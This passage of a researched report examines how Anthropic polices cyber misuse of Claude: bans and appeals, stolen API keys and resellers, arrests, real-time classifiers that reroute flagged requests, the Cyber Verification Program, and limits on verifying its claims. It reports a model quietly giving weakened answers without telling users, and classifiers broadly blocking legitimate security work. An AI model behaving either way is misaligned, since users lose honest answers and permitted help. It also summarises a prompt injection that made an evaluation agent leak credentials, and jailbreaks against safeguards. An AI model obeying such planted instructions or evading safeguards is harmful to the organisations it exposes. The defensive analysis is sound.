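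Even the research version may reveal more than Anthropic intended. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a copy of Clio on their own computers with invented medical chats. An attacker who knew a person's age, gender and one symptom could recover the medical history from up to 65 percent of the chats, and was almost always right when he thought he had succeeded. The success rate fell as the number of other conversations grew. A model that checked the summaries for private information missed major leaks.

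Anthropic acknowledged the risk, commented on how feasible such an attack would be, and said it was exploring better filters and tighter access. It also commissioned a privacy audit from Imperial College London for its 2026 program with outside researchers, and the auditors couldn't identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit didn't consider an attacker among the outside researchers or their acquaintances. They want a mathematical guarantee of privacy, which Tamkin and colleagues had argued is difficult to apply to written summaries.

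The experiment shows a risk in publishing summaries, and Anthropic could avoid it by publishing less. It couldn't give up the safety version of Clio so easily, because catching an attacker who uses several accounts requires some way to link them.

### How many accounts Anthropic bans

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). The earlier totals come from Anthropic's January 2026 edition of the same page, *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) and *Platform Security* (2025). The number of appeals for late 2025 comes from No AI Lockout's *Public Data. Public Sources*, a campaign page that relays Anthropic's figures.

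| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Appeals per 100 bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 3.3 |
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 5.1 |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 3.6 |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 3.5 |

Anthropic gives no reason for the jump. Automated sign-ups might explain it, since one operator can open thousands of accounts. Between August 2025 and January 2026, Anthropic also broadened the page's description of what can lead to a ban, adding the terms of service and the rules on which countries it serves to the Usage Policy. That change can't explain the rise from 1.45 million, because that figure already appeared under the broader description.

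Anthropic's ban totals are a poor guide to how many hackers it catches, because they also include people banned for opening an account from a country it doesn't serve. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts banned for cyber misuse over one year. These were only the accounts whose techniques Anthropic knew enough to classify, so the full number is higher, but it is probably still a very small share of the millions of banned accounts.

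Appeals give a rough idea of how often Anthropic bans accounts by mistake. Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans on appeal in the first half of 2026, about 11 percent of the appeals it received, compared with about 3 percent in the previous six months and 4 percent in late 2024. Its systems may have become less accurate as they banned more people, or its reviewers may have become more lenient. The reversals were less than half a percent of all 11.4 million bans, but many people who lose an account unfairly probably never appeal.

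## What banning the accounts achieved

Banning a Claude account may only delay a criminal who has already stolen the records of several organizations, so the ban can matter less to them than to an honest user who relies on Claude.

A ban takes effect at once, so it stops an agent even in the middle of a break-in. But any programs the agent has already installed on the victim's network can keep running without Claude.

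Anthropic hasn't said how many accounts the extortionist had, or whether it found them all at once. In the espionage campaign, Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it identified them, so GTG-1002 could have kept working through any account that Anthropic had yet to find. Banning the first account immediately alerts the attacker, who may move before investigators find the rest, but waiting lets the thefts continue.

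### Warning other defenders

Anthropic also shared indicators of compromise from the extortion campaign, but didn't name the recipients. In the announcement, it wrote that the indicators went to "relevant authorities", and in the full report, to "key partners".

Recipients can use the same indicators in different ways. A security company can block the attacker's addresses for all its customers. Another AI company can search its own accounts for those addresses and might find that the attacker has switched to its models. The police can ask a hosting company who paid for a server.

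Anthropic published none of the indicators, so a hospital that wasn't a partner had nothing to compare with its own logs. In September 2026, however, Anthropic published internet addresses and domains that attackers had used, and the places where ShinyHunters affiliates sent stolen data. Martin contrasted this with similar reports by OpenAI, which don't give security teams such indicators.

### Telling the victims

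Anthropic did not mention telling victims in either of its August 2025 descriptions of the campaign. In November it wrote that it had notified organizations affected by the espionage campaign "as appropriate". In September 2026 it wrote that it had worked with victims of the ShinyHunters affiliates, authorities and partner companies to deal with the threats. It doesn't appear to have said whether it contacted the 17 organizations in the extortion campaign. It may have done so without mentioning it, or left that to the authorities.

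An organization that has received a ransom note already knows about the theft, but the note contains only what the attacker wants it to believe. A victim with two or three days to decide whether to pay needs to know whether the note is true. Anthropic was unusually well placed to help, because the attacker's sessions passed through its servers. Records of those sessions could show which files Claude had read, which passwords it had collected and how the attacker planned to get back in.

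A warning would matter even more to an organization that had not yet received a note, since it might not have known about the break-in. The donors in the simulated "profit plan" are even worse off, because they could learn of the danger only from the charity or the criminal.

Anthropic may have had trouble working out whom to warn. An agent's records contain network addresses and file names, which don't always identify an organization, and some of the 17 may have been scanned without losing anything. The phrase "as appropriate" allows for such cases, but outsiders can't tell from it how many of the affected organizations in the espionage campaign Anthropic notified.

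### What the ban left in place

Anthropic could close the accounts, but most of what the attacker had gained was out of its reach.

| What the attacker had | After the ban | Who could do something about it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude accounts | Closed | Anthropic |
| Stolen records | Still in the attacker's hands | Police, if they seized every copy |
| Passwords and ways into networks | Usable until the victim changes or removes them | The victim |
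| Ransom demands | Deadlines still running | The victim, with help from police or specialists |
| Malicious software and the instruction file | Still on the attacker's computer | Police, if they seized it |
| Freedom to try again | Unaffected | Police and courts |

Changing the passwords may not be enough to get an intruder out. The ShinyHunters affiliates created new credentials inside victims' systems to keep their access after a reset. The French-speaking activist whom Anthropic labels GTG-50029 broke into at least 14 organizations in the spring of 2026 and tampered with a victim's backups, so that restoring from them would reinfect the victim's systems.

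The activist also built a search engine for looking up people affiliated with a political movement by name, and published it on the dark web, so banning the activist from Claude wouldn't take it offline. The search engine combined records from the break-ins with tens of millions of rows of data from older leaks, including national health identifiers.

More than a year after Anthropic's announcement, there is no public record of anyone being named, arrested or charged over the extortion campaign. Prosecutors sometimes keep charges secret until an arrest, so an investigation may be under way. As far as the public can tell, though, the person responsible is free and still has the data.

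### New accounts and resellers

The simplest way to regain access to Claude after a ban is to open another account. The extortionist would have lost little by starting again, because the instruction file, and probably Claude's logs, were on their own computer.

Anthropic's check at sign-up catches a returning attacker only if some detail of the new account matches information Anthropic already has. Some propaganda operations Anthropic described in September 2026 rotated through accounts or reached Claude through third-party services.

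One such service is a reseller, which sells access through accounts or keys it controls, so its customers never have to sign up with Anthropic. Anthropic describes networks of fraudulent resellers that use stolen keys and logins, replacing each when its usage runs out.

People who buy Claude access from resellers can't be sure what they are getting. GTG-50021, a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group, advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model. Its software also stole their Anthropic logins, which the group sold to other resellers. A banned criminal who bought access from the group would have paid for the wrong model and had his own logins stolen.

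### Stolen API keys

An API key works for whoever holds it. Anthropic describes what a thief gains from one as "loot", "compute" and "cover".

A thief can sell a stolen API key in established criminal markets or use it to run attacks at the owner's expense, which saves a lot of money for someone running many agents around the clock. Using the key also helps hide the thief, because the requests appear under the owner's name and an investigator who notices them initially sees a legitimate business.

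A criminal who hides behind a stolen key is also harder to ban. Anthropic can close a criminal's own account without hurting anyone else, but disabling a stolen key cuts off the owner's software from Claude until the owner installs a new one. The thief may also have plenty of other keys.

GTG-50029 ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. The activist wrote a program that searched public software packages for keys that developers had left in them by mistake. The program tested the keys and switched between those that worked, mixing the activist's requests with the owners' ordinary traffic. Anthropic therefore couldn't end the campaign just by banning an account the activist had opened.

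The ShinyHunters affiliates found AI keys while stealing from companies for other reasons, and switched their own attacks to those keys. The key they used for about three weeks was also used to continue attacks on a nonprofit and to work on a shop for stolen payment cards. Anthropic doesn't say what ended the abuse, or whether the key's owner had noticed the charges.

GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal, began targeting AI keys in their own right. The attacker had previously broken into hotel-booking and financial technology companies. They took about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim and sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million by extorting the victim or selling the data.

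GTG-50020 then attacked an AI vendor that used an automated system for evaluations. The attacker planted instructions in that system that caused it to reveal its credentials, including keys for several companies' models. The attacker's software automatically switched to the stolen keys and kept attacking the vendor and unrelated targets.

Another campaign from the same servers attacked roughly 30 AI companies in about four days. GTG-50020 had found a method that worked once and repeated it with small changes. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the 30 lost keys. The attacker's stated goal was to reach an unreleased Claude model. It tried more than a dozen ways to do so, and all of them failed.

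In both the ShinyHunters and GTG-50020 cases, the attackers took the keys from Anthropic's customers and did not break into Anthropic's own systems. Anthropic can watch for misuse of a key, but it can't stop a customer from leaving one in a public place. It advises organizations to guard AI keys as carefully as the passwords to their working systems.

Criminals may have a large supply of stolen AI keys. In March 2026 a group called TeamPCP put malicious code into LiteLLM, a free program that connects users to more than 100 language models. The security firm CloudSEK found that the attack had collected cloud keys and other secrets from more than 2,500 organizations (Krebs on Security, 2026). LiteLLM's users normally need AI keys to connect to commercial models, so the stolen secrets probably included many of them, though the 2,500 figure isn't a count of AI keys.

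### Other companies' models and open-weight models

An attacker can also switch to another company's model, and a ban by one company hardly slows an attacker who already has alternatives set up. Some attackers in Anthropic's September 2026 report already used more than one company's model. GTG-50029 had agents check findings from different models, and GTG-50020 stole several companies' keys at once.

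Switching models has also become easier. GTG-1002 had to build the program that divided its attacks into small jobs for Claude. Anyone can now download attack frameworks that do much the same thing, and several of the operations in the 2026 report used them or modified versions of them. An attacker who loses access to one model can keep the rest of the system.

An attacker who uses an open-weight model may have no account to ban. The developer publishes the model, and anyone with suitable hardware can download and run a copy. The developer doesn't see the requests made to that copy and can't switch it off. A security company can still block the attacker's servers, but no developer has the attacker's requests passing through its own computers, as Anthropic did during the extortion campaign.

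Such a model can be useful without matching Claude. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, the testers who scored more than twice as much as their colleagues ran Claude Code with a model from DeepSeek, which publishes many of its models this way.

### Whether bans only move attackers elsewhere

With so many ways back, attackers may respond to bans by simply moving from one model to another. The price of another AI account is trivial for criminals who earn as much as ShinyHunters. According to *FBI Links ShinyHunters Arrest to 140 Breaches* (Ticong, 2026), the FBI has tied over 140 breaches to the group, whose victims have paid it at least $70 million. That averages around $500,000 per breach, even counting the victims who paid nothing.

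ShinyHunters also continued its attacks after the bans. Anthropic disclosed on 10 September 2026 that it had banned accounts associated with the group. On 22 September ShinyHunters announced that it had broken into the FBI's jobs website and stolen data on the bureau's staff. It got in through a flaw in PeopleSoft, Oracle's personnel software, that it had already been exploiting in June. The bans may still have slowed some of the group's attacks. Nobody has shown that the people who attacked the FBI were the ones Anthropic had banned, or that they used Claude.

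Even so, a delay can protect people. The extortionist reached at least 17 organizations in about a month, roughly four a week. At that pace, a ban that stopped the attacker for a week would have spared about four organizations. Most of that benefit would be lost if the attacker opened a new account the next morning, and some of it if they carried on by hand. Anthropic hasn't said whether this attacker came back. It also hasn't published how often or how soon banned attackers return, which is the information most needed to settle the argument.

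GTG-50020's behavior is evidence that models aren't interchangeable. This attacker already had keys for several companies' models and could have downloaded others for free, but made more than a dozen attempts to reach an unreleased Claude. The trade in stolen Claude access is further evidence, although some buyers may just want cheap computing. If criminals will work that hard to get the best models, losing access to one probably hinders them somewhat.

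How much a ban hinders an attacker depends on the attacker. It may have greatly hindered the UK ransomware seller, who apparently depended on AI. Losing one key would hardly have affected GTG-50029, which had a supply of them and could write a custom scanner.

Sharing indicators can make it harder for a banned attacker to continue. If security products everywhere block the attacker's servers, the attacker has to rent and set up new ones, even after moving to another model. Other defenders benefit even if the attacker never returns to Claude. Indicators that Google and Silent Push had reported probably helped Anthropic, in turn, to stop a North Korean group at sign-up.

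But AI is making it easier for attackers to replace what an indicator exposes. GTG-20006, the Russian espionage operator, had already automated much of that work. Anthropic argues that a capable attacker could in theory replace exposed resources faster than defenders can respond. An internet address that would once have been useful as an indicator for weeks may then be useful for only a few hours.

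Bans also make the attacker harder to watch. As Anthropic acknowledges, it sees only what people do with Claude. If the attacker moves to another company's model, that company may lack the evidence to recognize them, and if they run an open-weight model on their own computer, no AI company will see them. This is a reason to share evidence quickly, and perhaps sometimes to delay a ban briefly, but it is not a good reason to leave the account open, because Anthropic would then be knowingly supplying the agent used to extort more people.

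### What arrests add

In the autumn of 2026, police in several countries went after the people in ShinyHunters. The Hacker News' *FBI Arrests Another ShinyHunters Suspect Reportedly Involved in Its Jobs Portal Hack* (2026) lists three arrests:

- **Netherlands, 15 September:** Dutch police arrested a 24-year-old man from Amsterdam. A court later ordered his detention for 90 days, as Corder (2026), in *Dutch police arrest a suspected ShinyHunters member; court orders 90-day detention*, reported for the Associated Press.
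- **Jordan, late September:** The authorities detained a teenager whom investigators suspect of leading the group.
- **Pennsylvania, October:** The FBI arrested a Canadian citizen, according to US news outlets. On 9 October, when the bureau's director announced the arrest, prosecutors had not made any charges public.

An arrest does more than an account ban, because a person in custody can't open a new account or buy a stolen key the same evening. The police can also search the suspect's computers, which may hold stolen data and records of who else was involved, and the suspect may give them information. Sources told Reuters that the teenager in Jordan was helping the FBI find other members (Greig, 2026, *Alleged ShinyHunters member reportedly detained in Jordan, assisting law enforcement*). The Pennsylvania arrest became public six days after Reuters reported this, but no published report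 connects the two.

The timing can also help a victim directly. The security journalist Brian Krebs reported in *ShinyHunters Extorted Boeing Spin-off Prior to Arrests* (2026) that the group was extorting Jeppesen ForeFlight, an aviation business that Boeing had recently sold, when the Jordanian authorities detained the teenager. Even then, other members might have had copies of the data.

Criminal groups can replace people as well as accounts. According to Krebs, the teenager took control of the ShinyHunters name immediately after the Dutch arrest, and then boasted about the FBI theft. The group's leak site went offline around the end of September, reportedly because of police action, but by 5 October the group was back on the messaging app Telegram, promising to revive an old criminal forum. The group had also survived an earlier operation in which, SecurityWeek reported, French police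 arrested several suspected members.

The same thing may have happened in TeamPCP. Australian police arrested two suspected members in August 2026. One of them had told Krebs on Security that he stopped working for the group in March, before the LiteLLM attack, and that somebody else had taken over, though he had an obvious interest in saying so.

None of the reports cited here on the ShinyHunters arrests credits information from Anthropic. Anthropic says it engaged government authorities about the group, but that doesn't establish that its evidence reached the investigators in these cases or helped them. Krebs had publicly linked the teenager to the group in November 2025, about ten months before the arrest. An arrest can come long after a suspect is identified, especially when the suspect lives abroad.

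Prosecutors can go further once they have a suspect in custody. Connor Moucka pleaded guilty to a hacking conspiracy that compromised more than 165 organizations and extorted some of them for millions of dollars, according to the Justice Department's *Canadian Man Pleads Guilty to Hacking U.S. Cloud Storage Provider*. Police arrested him six months after the breaches began. A conviction can send a criminal to prison, though not necessarily permanently. The man arrested in Amsterdam had left prison earlier in 2026 after a previous hacking conviction, Greig reports.

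A report from Anthropic did lead to an arrest in at least one case unrelated to hacking. Constantin (2026), in *‘You are never truly anonymous’*, describes how the company alerted police to a chat in which a woman allegedly threatened to shoot up a sheriff's office in Florida, and deputies arrested her at home. Klein believes the extortionist is outside the United States, which would make an arrest much harder. US investigators would first have to identify the attacker and then get another country's police to make the arrest.

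## How risky requests are now blocked before Claude answers

Bans and arrests come after an attacker has used Claude. Anthropic began trying to step in sooner with Claude Opus 4.7, released on 16 April 2026. It now screens requests for risky hacking work as they arrive and blocks many of them, using what it calls real-time safeguards.

Anthropic's classifiers could already stop an answer in 2025. The new ones go further by blocking whole kinds of security work by default, including some that legitimate professionals do. They can block a request based on the kind of work it involves, without determining whether the user is a criminal.

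That April, Anthropic also unveiled Claude Mythos Preview, a more powerful model that raised fears that AI could hack software before anyone had secured it. Anthropic gave the model only to a small group of organizations that protect critical software, under a program called Project Glasswing. Help Net Security's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 with automated cybersecurity safeguards* explains that Anthropic wanted to test the blocks on a less capable model before releasing a model like Mythos more widely.

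Anthropic can block requests far more readily than it bans accounts, because a mistaken block does much less harm. An honest user loses one answer, or gets one from a weaker model. Most alerts about a rare crime are false, so Anthropic can't ban everyone its classifiers flag. It tells users in its usage policy that a block "does not by itself indicate a violation".

### What happens to a flagged request

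Classifiers check every request to Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. They check everything the model reads, including the user's latest message, files, web search results and the model's memory. If the extortionist had used one of these models, the classifiers would have checked the instruction file along with each request. But they can also block an honest user's request because of something in a file that somebody else wrote.

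*Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a two-stage check on Opus 5. A probe first reads the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text. Because the model computes these anyway, the probe adds little computation and can run on every request. It sends anything it flags to a second check.

When the classifiers flag a request as risky hacking work, the conversation normally switches to Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model. The user sees a notice, and a label shows which model wrote the answer. Opus 4.8 handles the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. If users have turned off automatic switching, the conversation pauses and they decide what to do. Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards and may also block the request, in which case the user gets no answer.

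Companies that build Claude into their own software have to set up the switch themselves. Until they do, their software receives only a refusal. For Fable 5, a more powerful model, Anthropic adds a code that identifies which classifier blocked the request, so developers can tell a block from a refusal by Claude itself.

The classifiers can also interrupt an answer that Claude has started writing. Because an agent sends a new request at every turn of its loop, they can block a request in the middle of a break-in.

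Handing a request to Opus 4.8 limits the help an attacker can get but may not eliminate it. When Anthropic tested Fable 5 on hacking tasks with its classifiers on, Fable 5 did about as well as Opus 4.8, because Opus 4.8 was answering. Opus 4.8 is almost certainly better at hacking than the models the extortionist had in mid-2025, so an attacker today would get better help than he did if Opus 4.8's own safeguards let a request through.

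Anthropic tells users when it blocks a cybersecurity request. Fortune (2026) contrasted this with how Fable 5 at first handled requests about building advanced AI, when it gave deliberately weakened answers without telling the user. After complaints, Anthropic said it would make those interventions visible too, in a statement quoted in the Hacker News forum discussion *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*. Attackers can also learn from a visible notice that a classifier flagged their request, but honest users need to know why an answer got worse.

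### Prohibited uses and dual uses

Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, in its version of July 2026, divides the blocked work into two categories:

- Prohibited uses are nearly always malicious and have little or no value for defense. Anthropic's examples are mass data exfiltration (copying large amounts of data out of a network) and writing ransomware.
- High-risk dual uses can serve attackers or defenders. Anthropic's examples are exploiting vulnerabilities and developing offensive security tools. It blocks these by default but lets defenders apply to have the block lifted.

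Much security work falls outside both categories. On Opus 5, anyone can ask Claude to look for flaws in source code, the text programmers write. Anthropic blocks requests to look for flaws in binaries, the finished programs a computer runs, because it considers them more likely to come from an attacker. Outsiders often have only the binary of a commercial product. As the blogger thezvi noted in *Claude Opus 5*, the rule favors companies that keep their source code private. It hinders criminals studying such a product, but also customers who want to check what they've bought.

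The table sorts the extortion campaign by these categories. The sorting is approximate, since Anthropic publishes only a few examples of each.

| Part of the campaign | Closest category | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning for vulnerable gateways | Probably high-risk dual use | Penetration testers do this too |
| Breaking in and collecting passwords | High-risk dual use | It involves exploiting vulnerabilities |
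| Altering and writing tunneling tools | High-risk dual use, or prohibited if the purpose is plain | Testers also build tools like these |
| Copying victims' data in bulk | Prohibited | Anthropic gives this as an example |
| Sorting records and setting the ransom | Neither, judging by the examples | The work resembles accounting |
| Writing the ransom note | Extortion, which Anthropic's rules forbid | It needs no technical skill, so a hacking classifier may not cover it |

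Under its current policy, Anthropic would block the break-ins and the thefts. The change matters most for the extortionist's cover story that the work was authorized testing. Anthropic now blocks penetration testing on its public Opus models even when the user claims to have permission, unless it has verified the account.

The categories fit the business side of the campaign least well, because a request to summarize a victim's budget doesn't resemble hacking. Anthropic does forbid extortion, and other classifiers may screen for it.

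None of this proves that today's classifiers would catch the campaign. A rule against exploiting vulnerabilities works only if the classifier detects that a particular command is part of an exploit. Somebody would have to replay the campaign's requests against the current models to find out.

### The Cyber Verification Program

Defenders who need Claude's help with the blocked kinds of work can apply to the Cyber Verification Program, which started alongside the blocks in April. At first, the program had a single level of access, which gave vetted security teams fewer blocks on Opus and Sonnet models. Only members of Project Glasswing got access to Mythos.

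Glasswing gave Anthropic a strong argument for letting more defenders use its models. Its partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026). Owners can fix those flaws before criminals use them, although fixing a flaw takes further work after it is found.

Anthropic argued in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (August 2026) that the greatest risk comes from letting users instruct the model directly. It therefore widened access through a tool that uses Mythos 5 to scan a customer's own code and return a list of flaws with suggested fixes, but gives the customer no way to ask the model for an exploit.

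Direct access followed on 6 October 2026, when Anthropic merged its two programs into one with three tiers, all of which include Mythos models. The table is based on the current version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Responding to break-ins, analyzing malware, confirming that a flaw is real | Authorized penetration testing, writing exploits and attack tools | Testing critical systems such as power grids, flight systems and transfers between banks |
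| Who can apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations only | Organizations only |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

Individuals who apply for Defense Access must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organizations supply their legal name, address and registration number. All applicants also describe their security work.

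Red Team Access requires evidence that the applicant tests security professionally. A testing firm can show an accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a flaw. A small firm without either must have been in business for at least a year, employ two certified testers, and supply evidence such as a client reference. Companies that test their own systems must confirm that someone with authority over those systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government.

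These checks require documents instead of the kind of unsupported claim the extortionist made, but they mainly establish who the applicant is. Anthropic doesn't appear to contact the owner of each system a tester attacks, so it still relies on approved testers to stay within their permission. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, most of the testers who used an agent went beyond theirs.

A verified account would also be worth more to a thief than an ordinary one, which is probably why Anthropic's account security requirements are so strict. Members must use multi-factor authentication, which requires something besides a password to log in, and replace API keys at least every seven days. A seven-day limit would have cut short the ShinyHunters affiliates' three-week use of a stolen key. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will stop accepting long-lived keys for Defense Access. Anthropic also requires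 background checks and devices that the organization controls for the two higher tiers.

Anthropic still forbids extortion in every tier, along with denial-of-service attacks, the mass destruction of data, and any request in which the user states a malicious purpose. In July it said it would block bulk data theft and ransomware regardless of a user's approval, but its published list of forbidden uses no longer mentions either. The list isn't meant to be complete, so both may still be forbidden for verified testers.

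The program may not admit some legitimate defenders. Another version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page, from October, lists reasons for turning down an organization, including doubts about its identity, a risk that a government could force it to hand over access, and a customer base made up mainly of military, intelligence or police agencies. A security firm needs separate approval to use its access on behalf of clients. Anthropic also normally requires members to let it keep their data so that it can look for misuse, with exceptions for some organizations.

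OpenAI also limits its strongest hacking help to vetted users. By mid-April 2026 it was publicizing a program called Trusted Access for Cyber. On 30 April, TechCrunch reported that OpenAI was restricting access to a model named Cyber, after criticizing Anthropic for limiting Mythos. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, lists both among its sources.

### Legitimate work that the classifiers block

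Anthropic tells Opus 5 users that the safeguards affect "a narrow set of higher-risk requests". But in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), which announced the new tiers, it wrote that the safeguards on its public models "block most cyber work". Both can be true because security work is a small part of what people ask Claude to do. A penetration tester may have most requests blocked, even though someone who writes marketing copy may never see a block.

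Complaints started before Fable 5 came out. In early June 2026 yurukusa, a developer who maintains free safety add-ons for Claude Code, told users that blocks on their legitimate work came from a defect in the classifier and were not their fault. The blocked work included checking their own systems for weaknesses and installing software on their own circuit boards.

Fable 5 made the problem worse for many users because Anthropic set its blocks more broadly. Another developer, rentierdigital, logged 42 requests over four days in July, including a security audit and repairs to a login system. From the second day, the developer often saw notices of a switch to another model. Both developers described their own experience, so their accounts are evidence of what kind of work triggers a block, but not of how common blocks are.

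Anthropic calls Fable's blocks "intentionally broad". It probably made them broad because it hadn't solved the problem of making safeguards both strong and precise, which it described as "a major challenge" in June, the month Fable 5 came out. It also wrote then that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong enough to release a model like Mythos generally. A company can make a classifier stronger by making it less precise, but this most hurts honest users whose work looks like an attack.

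Anthropic adjusted the classifiers several times in 2026. In June, it said it was tuning them to trigger less often on harmless requests. The largest announced change came in July with Opus 5. *Introducing Claude Opus 5* says Anthropic expected the model's cyber classifiers to intervene "around 85% less often" than Fable 5's.

That figure was a forecast based on Anthropic's own testing, but results from the coding benchmark Frontier-Bench fit it well. According to thezvi, safety classifiers triggered 42 percent of the time with Fable 5 and 5 percent with Opus 5, a fall of 88 percent. The benchmark consists of programming tasks, so most of the triggers with Fable were probably mistakes. OpenAI's Sol never triggered its classifiers there. OpenAI's method may be more precise or just more permissive, and a test made up of harmless tasks can't show which.

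The 85 percent partly reflects Anthropic's decision to allow more kinds of work on Opus 5, such as looking for flaws in source code, so it doesn't measure classifier accuracy alone. Anthropic allowed this work because it judged the model less dangerous. In its tests, Opus 5 came close to Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities but was far behind at turning them into working attacks. Thezvi wondered why Anthropic couldn't apply the improvement to Fable as well. This is probably because Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, so a request that slips past Fable's classifiers reaches a much more capable model.

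When a classifier blocks a request before Claude has written anything, Anthropic charges for the request if its subject is biology, the development of advanced AI, or copying Claude's reasoning. Anthropic says this is because these subjects have the lowest false positive rates, as of September 2026. Cybersecurity isn't among them, which implies that the classifiers are more likely to block a harmless request about cybersecurity than one about any of those subjects.

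Verification helps, but Anthropic warns that approved users may still be blocked from work their tier allows, and it expects to reject some eligible applicants by mistake. Security teams also have good reason to apply before they need access, because a hospital that discovers a break-in can't wait two days for approval, let alone two weeks.

### Why investigators found no attacks on Fable or Mythos

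Anthropic's September 2026 report provides the most striking evidence in favor of the safeguards. In the hacking cases, which run from December 2025 to August 2026, attackers used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious hacking on Fable or Mythos, and mentioned the safeguards on those models when it reported this. (People had misused the stronger models in one other way. One case involved distillation, which means training another AI model on Claude's output.)

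Restricted access is probably enough to explain the absence of attacks using Mythos. Until October, only vetted organizations could instruct it directly, so a criminal would have had to steal access or gain it by deception. GTG-50020 tried to do so with an unreleased Claude model and failed. Because so few attackers could send Mythos a request, the absence of attacks is very weak evidence of how well any classifier works.

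Restricted access can't be the explanation for Fable, because anyone could buy it. But Fable 5 only came out in June 2026, and Anthropic then had to withdraw it because of US export controls. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that it returned on 1 July. Attackers therefore had access for only part of June, July and August, out of the about nine months that the report covers. Investigators also need time to find an attacker, so they may not yet have noticed somebody who started using Fable in August.

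Because of the switch to Opus 4.8, "no malicious activity on Fable" doesn't have to mean that no attackers used Fable. If a criminal asked Fable 5 for help with a break-in and the classifier caught the request, Opus 4.8 would receive it. Any help the criminal then got would come from an Opus model, and Anthropic might well count it as misuse of Opus. The classifier would have kept the stronger model out of the attack, but the attack could still have gone ahead.

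Outside testing gives more direct evidence about the classifiers. Before the launch, Anthropic paid people to look for jailbreaks, ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. SecurityWeek reported that they found no universal jailbreak after more than 1,000 hours. Some security experts still doubted that the safeguards would be enough, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Fable 5 Is a "Mythos-Class" LLM Available to All, Anthropic Announces*.

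The doubts were reasonable, since a jailbreak prompted the export controls. The earlier test result may still have been correct, because a technique can work on some requests without being universal. But 1,000 hours of searching did not find every technique that mattered. The classifier Anthropic added before Fable's return blocks that technique in over 99 percent of cases. An attacker using an agent can try many times, so even a small failure rate may matter, unless Anthropic notices the repeated attempts and closes the account.

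There is less evidence about the blocks on Opus and Sonnet, the models attackers used. Anthropic had no such blocks before April 2026, and several of the cases began before then. In its summary, Anthropic identifies the models only by family, so readers can't tell how many attackers were using a version with the new safeguards. CyberXero was active in July 2026 and ran Claude Code, but Claude Code can also run other companies' models, so this doesn't prove that Claude did the work or that the blocks failed.

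The most useful figure would be confirmed attacks per million sessions on otherwise similar models with and without the blocks. Without that figure, restricted access looks like the main reason for Mythos's clean record. Fable's record probably reflects both its short time on the market and the classifiers, but how much each contributed is a guess.

Restricted access will explain less from now on. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026) keeps the same division, with Fable available to everyone under strong safeguards and Mythos available to users the company has verified. But the verified group is no longer a small set of organizations. An individual researcher with a paid plan and a passport can now apply for Mythos, and Anthropic aims to answer in two days.

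## How far Anthropic's account can be checked

Nearly everything public about the extortion campaign comes from Anthropic, whose product the attacker used. Reporters added some remarks by Jacob Klein, who works for Anthropic. The coverage includes no account of a break-in from a victim and no description of the attacks from an outside security company.

### What an outsider can test

Anthropic's account is technically plausible. Claude Code reads a standing instruction file, Carlini and colleagues had already shown that a model can find damaging secrets in a large collection of emails, and in later experiments Claude Code completed simulated attacks for a few dollars. None of this confirms that this person ran a campaign against 17 organizations in the way Anthropic describes.

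An outsider would need a victim's name or some trace of the attacker to confirm the break-ins, and Anthropic published neither. Some victims probably told regulators or patients about a theft in 2025, but outsiders cannot match those notices to this campaign.

The extortion campaign is the lead case in Anthropic's August report, and one of the hardest to check. The ransomware seller in the same report is easier to check, because Anthropic printed the address of the seller's website, a contact email and pictures of the forum advertisements. A researcher could use these to confirm that somebody was selling the product, but not that Claude wrote it.

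The exhibits illustrate what Anthropic says it saw, but they can't serve as evidence that it saw it, because Anthropic labels them as simulated. It is also unclear who wrote them. In the announcement, Anthropic says its threat intelligence team created the ransom note for demonstration. The caption in the full report describes it as a simulated note "generated by Claude after analyzing extracted files", which could refer to either the exhibit or the real notes it imitates. The exhibits also contain misspellings that language models rarely make, such as "AMMOUNT" and "NEGOTION", so a person may have typed those parts, perhaps copying the attacker's style.

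Internet addresses and file fingerprints would have let victims and security companies confirm the break-ins. They would have shown much less about Claude's part, because a scan looks much the same whether a person or Claude runs it. The best evidence of Claude's part is the record of the attacker's sessions, which Anthropic holds.

Investigators can sometimes infer the use of AI from an attack itself. According to The Stack, a technology news site, the security firm Volexity concluded in an October 2025 report that a group it believed was linked to China was using language models. Volexity based this on the group's nonsensical decisions, its pace and the variety of its campaigns, but warned that no single piece of evidence was conclusive. This method cannot produce an estimate like "80 to 90 percent".

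### Where the accounts disagree

Anthropic's own documents and the press differ on several details of the extortion campaign.

| Detail | One version | Another version |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Identified in June 2025 (Anthropic, November report) | Took place in July 2025 (The Hacker News) |
| Duration | At least 17 organizations in "just the last month" (Anthropic, full report) | Over three months (Gizmodo) |
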